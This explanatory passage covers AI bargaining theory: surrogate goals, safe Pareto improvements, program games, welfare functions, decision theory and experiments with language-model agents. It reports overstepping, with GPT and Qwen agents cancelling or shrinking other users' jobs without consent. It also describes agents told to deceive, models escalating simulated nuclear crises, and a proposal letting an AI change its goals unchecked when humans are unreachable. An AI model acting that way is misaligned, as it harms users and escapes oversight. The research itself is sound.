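A different approach, surrogate goals, leaves the bargaining as it is and makes its failure less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the surrogate goal as a "honeypot". The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda credits a precursor to Werner Raub, who in 1990 studied how players could escape the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing their preferences.

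The target of a threat adopts a goal that it doesn't originally care about, such as keeping someone from pressing a harmless button. It then responds to threats against the button exactly as it would to threats against what it values. If the threatener finds the button slightly cheaper to threaten, it will threaten that instead. Clifton gives these payoffs, in which Target is the original agent and not the representative that has taken on the new goal:

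| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to the true goal, Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the true goal, Target refuses | −10 | −2 |
| Threat to the surrogate goal, Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the surrogate goal, Target refuses | 0 | −1.9 |

Suppose Target refuses 20% of threats. Without a surrogate goal, Target's average payoff from a threat is −6 and Threatener's is 3.6. With one, Target's average rises to −4 and Threatener's to 3.62. Target gains because Threatener now carries out its threats against something worthless. Target still gives in as often as before, so it doesn't escape extortion.

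A surrogate goal works only if Target stays as willing to concede as before. Once nothing real is at risk, Target will be tempted to refuse more often, but if it refuses more than about 20.3% of threats to the surrogate goal, Threatener does better to go back to threatening the true goal. Threatener must therefore believe both that the surrogate goal is real and that it matters to Target's representative as much as the original did. AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can read directly, and an agent that tries to prove its new goal through its actions may have to neglect its old one. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it hard to set the discount.

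An agent that has come to care about the button may, by the same reasoning, adopt a second surrogate goal to protect it, and then a third. Clifton warns that Target could end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate goal, because each new goal has to be more tempting to threaten than the last.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them. The players don't know how the representatives will play, but they can jointly give them different goals and restrict their actions. The two main assumptions are that representatives never take a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does) and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The players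 can then switch to a new game with the same structure if each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the old game. They don't need to predict what will happen or agree on what would be fair.

The players still have to prove that their representatives have the new goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) avoid this in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* by using promises that anyone can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each claims the disputed part either by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. Instead, they agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out a mixture of real actions fixed in advance for each result.

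| Choices | Payoffs in the real dispute | Average payoffs with the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the paper game is 0.6 times the real payoff plus 2, so the countries' incentives are unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can produce by tossing a coin to choose between war and joint control. They can improve the other rows because each can also claim the entire seaway. This action is dominated, so neither would take it by default, but when one claims the seaway by navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a larger total than they could get in the ordinary dispute. The arrangement halves the chance of war when both choose their navies.

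Many disputes have no such improvement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Giving representatives new goals, as in the 2022 model, produced an SPI in 6% of the games. Paper games, which they call token games, produced one in 9%. When the players could also pay each other, 46% of the games had an SPI, though 71% of those SPIs helped only one of the two players. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use. Random payoffs are a crude model of real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

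Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agreements that involve outsiders. In a game of Chicken where a crash gives each player −9 and every other outcome gives them 6 in total, the players can agree never to crash in reality and to play a token game instead. Beforehand, they sell a security that pays its holder 24, the value saved by avoiding a real crash, if the token game ends in a crash. A buyer who expects each player to drive on one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for it. The players' incentives don't change, because a token crash still leaves each of them with −9 before counting the proceeds of the sale. But the 24 goes to the buyer instead of being destroyed, and the players keep what the buyer paid for the security. This works only if the buyer can't influence how the players play and the players don't commit beforehand to making a crash more likely.

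#### Would each side choose to take part?

An SPI is better for everyone than some default, but a player may have a third option that is better still. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. In the threat game, Target provably does better with a surrogate goal than without one. But it might do better still by binding its representative to refuse every threat, if Threatener would then stop making them, and the proof doesn't cover that option.

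DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to close the gap by letting players start from any program they like. In their main example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, the principals don't meet and both get 0. A renegotiation program makes the same demand as the player's original program. If the demands clash and both programs renegotiate, each proposes a fallback and accepts it if the proposals match. The fallback could be the third slot here, or a simulated conflict in a war over territory.

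If players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each does at least as well by adding renegotiation to whatever program it would have used. The players still have to agree on a fallback, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. Under similar assumptions, each player then gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, which is 1 in the meeting example. A player would get the same by conceding completely, so the result limits the damage from a failed negotiation but doesn't guarantee anyone a good deal. They also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

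These results assume that players choose their programs simultaneously, read each other's code exactly and can check how a program would have responded to a different opponent. The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful. The argument for it is that A can offer a fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against programs like A's, so B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk says in its 2026 agenda on SPIs that B might respond to something cruder, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. It also says that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives opponents little reason not to push for more.

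#### Could early decisions rule SPIs out?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, capable AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but this is not overwhelmingly likely. One danger is that early choices could destroy the incentive to take part. An AI that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may make higher demands, just as insured drivers may take more risks, and its counterpart would then have reason to refuse the SPI.

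The agenda considers two possible safeguards for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. The stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, also requires those demands to match what the agent would have asked for if it had known from the start that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI. If the stricter condition is necessary, developers may have to give an AI its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent with nothing at stake in the threats against its successor would set the demands.

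Developers could also accidentally make SPIs impossible. As a precaution, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk would add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone. This exception would need careful wording, since it lets an AI change its goals when nobody can check them.

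The agenda includes plans to test current models for these mistakes by checking whether they recommend irreversible commitments, overlook SPIs that would clearly help, or misunderstand how SPIs work. The tests would progress from conversations to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others, and the agenda includes a preliminary example. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, though this evidence is anecdotal. The Center recognises that training models to avoid these mistakes could make them put off commitments that would have supported an SPI.

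## What do experiments, human behaviour and decision theory add?

Transformative AI will probably have a different architecture from current systems. Clifton still sees value in experiments on current systems, because transformative AI may use some of today's deep learning methods, and because later research could build on the experiments even if it doesn't.

### A scheme for learning agents

Suppose two developers are about to release AI agents into the same environment, and both can simulate how any pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) would perform there. Clifton sketches how the agents could cooperate:

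1. The developers, or the agents themselves, agree on a welfare function, which is a formula for scoring an outcome by what both agents get from it.
2. They work out which pair of policies scores highest, and each agent follows its half of the pair.
3. Each agent watches for defection. Depending on what it can observe, it might check the other's actions, notice that its own rewards are lower than expected, or use a model trained to recognise defection.
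4. An agent that detects defection switches to a policy that punishes it.

The choice of welfare function affects who gets what. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* with a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is highest when both choose Bach (5, against 4 for Stravinsky). Nash welfare, the product of the two gains, is 4 for either concert but 4.5 if the players toss a fair coin between them, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Egalitarian welfare, the smaller of the two payoffs, is highest when both choose Stravinsky.

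Units also matter. If we triple the second player's payoffs, as if measuring them in smaller units, the sum favours Stravinsky by 8 to 7, while Nash welfare still favours the coin. Utilitarian welfare therefore makes sense only if we can compare the two agents' payoffs, and AI systems from different developers may have no common scale.

The harshest punishment for defection is to minimise the defector's payoff for ever, a policy game theorists call grim trigger. If the agents can see each other's actions perfectly, neither gains by defecting. But if one agent mistakenly concludes that the other has defected, cooperation ends and the punishment begins, permanently. If such mistakes occur in 1% of rounds, cooperation has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Clifton considers grim trigger extremely dangerous, and notes that it did poorly in studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He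 suggests more forgiving punishments, chosen with some randomness so that others can't easily exploit the agent.

The scheme covers only two agents with no private information. Clifton leaves open how to extend it and how quickly cooperation would deteriorate if the agents observed less of each other. He later worked with Maxime Riché on a version for agents that keep learning about their environment after deployment. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 update, however, he wrote that he didn't think the algorithm was very applicable in the real world.

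### What if developers don't agree on what is fair?

Stastny and colleagues, who included Clifton, tested what happens when developers skip the first step. They trained agents in separate runs, as separate companies might, and then paired them. One of their algorithms was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). When a LOLA agent adjusts its policy, it accounts for how the change will affect what its opponent learns next. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, agents that had trained together coordinated well, but different runs had settled on different concerts, so agents from separate runs often chose different concerts and got nothing.

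A second algorithm pursues a given welfare function and punishes defection. Stastny and colleagues tried it in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. Taking certain coins together produces the largest total but benefits one agent more, and the other agent can make the split more equal by sometimes taking a coin alone. The scores below run from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for the best possible outcome under one of the two welfare functions.

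| First agent's principle | Second agent's principle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Utilitarian | Averse to inequality | 0.12 |
| Averse to inequality | Utilitarian | 0.92 |
| Utilitarian | Either | 0.69 |

In the worst pairing, the utilitarian agent apparently mistook its partner's attempts to even out the shares for defection and punished them. The reverse pairing did well, so different principles cause trouble only when they lead to incompatible actions.

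The last row shows a partial remedy, an agent that can switch principles when it recognises that its partner is following a different one. But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's principle, so each developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents can fail completely. The problem of incompatible commitments therefore arises even in agents that nobody designed to make threats. This supports the suggestion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 update that developers should coordinate on bargaining standards.

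### Language models in games and crises

Early language models had trouble with punishment. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which Clifton helped supervise, adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over Europe until one wins. In the adapted version, nobody wins. Each year, players score the number of supply centres they hold minus their number of military units. Everyone does well if everyone disarms, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

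GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play, but many other models did not. Most models disarmed to some extent over the game. Mukobi and colleagues then added a player that copied GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had at most ten units. After that it switched to a policy trained for conquest in ordinary Diplomacy, and near the end it disarmed again to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the other models' cooperation and profit at their expense. The other models kept disarming beside an obviously aggressive neighbour, and their messages were "extremely dovish and credulous".

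Newer models have shown the opposite fault, though in a very different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. Deadlines also mattered, as GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit.

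Clifton asked how players react once others can make credible commitments, and these results are closer to a commitment race than to successful deterrence. However, the game encouraged conflict. If neither side had knocked the other out by the end, the side that was ahead won, so a compromise couldn't count as a success for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk has named both Welfare Diplomacy and Payne's simulation as possible settings for its tests of safe Pareto improvements.

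Clifton also wanted experiments on agents that can inspect each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the names in the code were scrambled so that it had to rely on the logic. That is impressive for a model now well behind the best, but an error rate of one in six would be far too high for a treaty that depended on reading the other side's code.

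In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to cooperate honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if success led to imitation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the payoff-maximisers took over. This is in line with the theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) confirms that mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other.

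AI agents can also waste value without making any threats. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the last shows how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who lost the slot.

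| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The causes were mostly mundane. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never acted. When GPT-5.6-sol teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but Opus 5 agents never did. In a fourth task, involving group orders and bookings, agents often committed to an order before reading a relevant message.

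Simple changes helped a lot in the merge queue. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead agent drop the last item, and the teams then reached 97%, better than the single agent. In effect, the researchers had given the teams a welfare function, the first step of Clifton's scheme. But rival powers, unlike users of a shared code repository, usually have no manager to defer to. The experiment is better evidence for Clifton's suspicion that AI systems may follow messy rules of thumb than for any of his explanations of war.

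### People in the loop

Some plans for safe AI keep people in charge of important decisions. Others train systems to imitate people, win their approval or infer what they want. In either case, human bargaining habits could influence what AI systems do. The habit of rejecting unfair offers, as in the Ultimatum Game, could leave fewer acceptable peace deals. In the earlier dispute in which A was stronger, any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize was better for both sides than war. If B's overseers reject any share below 0.45 as unfair, A can get at most 0.55. If A's overseers also believe that the stronger side deserves at least 0.6, no deal is possible.

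Human subjects often reach different bargains from those the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions recommend, so people might not accept the result if an AI had committed itself to one of these formulas. It is also unclear how well experiments between people predict how they will treat machines. For example, people tend to assume that others think fewer steps ahead than they do. Suppose several players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0, but a player who expects the others to average 50 will say 33. A player who believes the others are highly intelligent computers might choose quite differently.

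Clifton's main experimental evidence on commitment comes from a set of experiments on war that the political scientist Kai Quek published in 2017. Clifton reports that subjects in Quek's war game went to war much more often when commitments were not enforceable. This fits Fearon's theory and suggests that commitment problems affect real people as well as ideal reasoners. Payne, by contrast, found that credibility accelerated conflict, probably because committing to a threat has different effects from committing to a deal. Clifton wanted experiments that would separate these effects by letting people choose between committing to a threat and committing to bargain. He also asked how quickly they would commit, and whether higher stakes would change their behaviour.

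*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied congestion in mixed groups of people and AI agents. These groups had lower total costs than groups of only AI agents, but when AI agents made up a large share of a group, they had higher costs than the people did. People and AI agents can evidently react differently to the same warning, but the experiment didn't involve threats or offers.

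When people delegate to an AI, a threatener can target the delegate's resources, for instance by threatening to destroy its computers, or something the human overseer values for its own sake, such as the welfare of other beings. Clifton thinks threats of the second kind, which include threats to create suffering, might be much worse. He therefore wants to know what makes one target more attractive to threateners than the other, so that designers can steer threats towards the less harmful one. Surrogate goals have the same purpose. He would also study whether limiting contact between people and other parties' AI delegates could reduce the danger.

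### Reasons to hesitate before committing

The standard model of a rational agent is Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses, updates them on evidence and chooses the action with the best expected result. It also knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Real agents don't, because working out what follows takes computation. For example, the ten-billionth digit of π is fixed, but most people don't know it. The output of another agent's program is also a logical fact, so an agent may have the full code and still be unsure what the program will do.

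An agent's hypotheses may also all be false, which statisticians call model misspecification. This matters most when a decision is irreversible. In the agenda's game of Chicken, driving on is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver also drives on is below 10%. Suppose an agent's model puts that chance at 2%. Throwing out the steering wheel to commit to driving on then looks worthwhile. But if the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is wrong, and that in that case the other driver has a 50% chance of driving on, the overall chance rises to 11.6% and the agent should keep the wheel.

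This calculation is still too easy because it assumes the agent can describe how its model might be wrong, and often it can't. Clifton knew of no decision theory that allows for an agent revising its own list of hypotheses, and he suggested starting from existing work on decisions under ambiguity. Caution is also risky, since an agent that waits may let someone else commit first.

### Hofstadter's letter

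In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a puzzle about cooperation. In the version Clifton uses, 20 people receive the same letter and must each reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. Each C reply gives every other participant $2, and each D reply gives $5 to the person who sent it. The participants care only about their own money, and the letter tells them they were chosen for being highly rational. Each gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

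Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. One participant's letter has no effect on the others, so defecting earns $5 more whatever they do. If ten of the others cooperate, for example, a participant gets $25 by defecting and $20 by cooperating.

Evidential decision theory also considers what an action indicates about the world. If the participants think alike, one participant's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will too. Let *p* be the chance that each of the others cooperates if you do, and *q* the chance if you don't. Cooperating yields 38*p* on average and defecting yields 38*q* + 5, so cooperating is better if *p* − *q* is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

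The causal theorist can accept these figures and still defect. On this view, your choice may reveal what kind of group you are in, but it can't improve the group, so cooperating means giving up $5 just for good news about the group. The evidential theorist answers that people who reason this way can expect to end up poorer when they play with others like themselves. Some AI safety researchers prefer a third approach, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if every agent running the same decision procedure gave the same answer. Functional decision theory also favours cooperation if the participants share a procedure.

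Cooperating is easier to justify when there are more participants. With two others, even a perfect correlation wouldn't justify it, because the most they could give you is $4. With 2,500 others, a correlation of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to the whole universe. If the universe is infinite, as some physicists think, it may contain vast numbers of agents who reason as we do, and our decision to help them would be evidence that they are helping us. Clifton calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It is a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't affect each other.

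Clifton gives several reasons for taking non-causal reasoning seriously. It gives intuitively better answers in some thought experiments, philosophers have trouble saying what causation is, and others can exploit causal reasoners in some situations. He also cites a wager in favour of evidential reasoning. If evidential reasoning is right and the world is large, our choices matter far more than if causal reasoning is right, so someone who is unsure should act as though evidential reasoning is right. He says that getting an AI's decision theory right may be even more important than giving it the right goals.

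That is a very strong claim with little support. The wager needs a way to compare stakes between rival theories and a real correlation with distant agents, but Clifton had not settled what such a correlation consists of. It could be a tendency to decide alike on a range of problems, similar source code, or simply evidence about how many agents act in a certain way. Two copies of one AI system would easily pass the 13-point test, but it is much harder to say whether strangers would. Clifton acknowledges that the bargaining theory is incomplete, that simulations can provide only limited information about distant agents, and that reasoning about those agents may expose an agent to new dangers. He thinks these problems should be solved before anyone treats acausal trade as a serious possibility, and adds that formal theories of rationality may be of little use for opaque machine learning systems.

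Decision theory could still affect conflicts between AI systems on Earth, since training may give a system a decision theory that nobody chose. Oesterheld showed that when an AI tries to maximise its overseer's approval, its decision theory depends on how both it and the overseer calculate the expected value of actions. The Center on Long-Term Risk now asks how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use safe Pareto improvements. It warns that these views don't correct themselves, so later systems could inherit them from earlier AIs and people.
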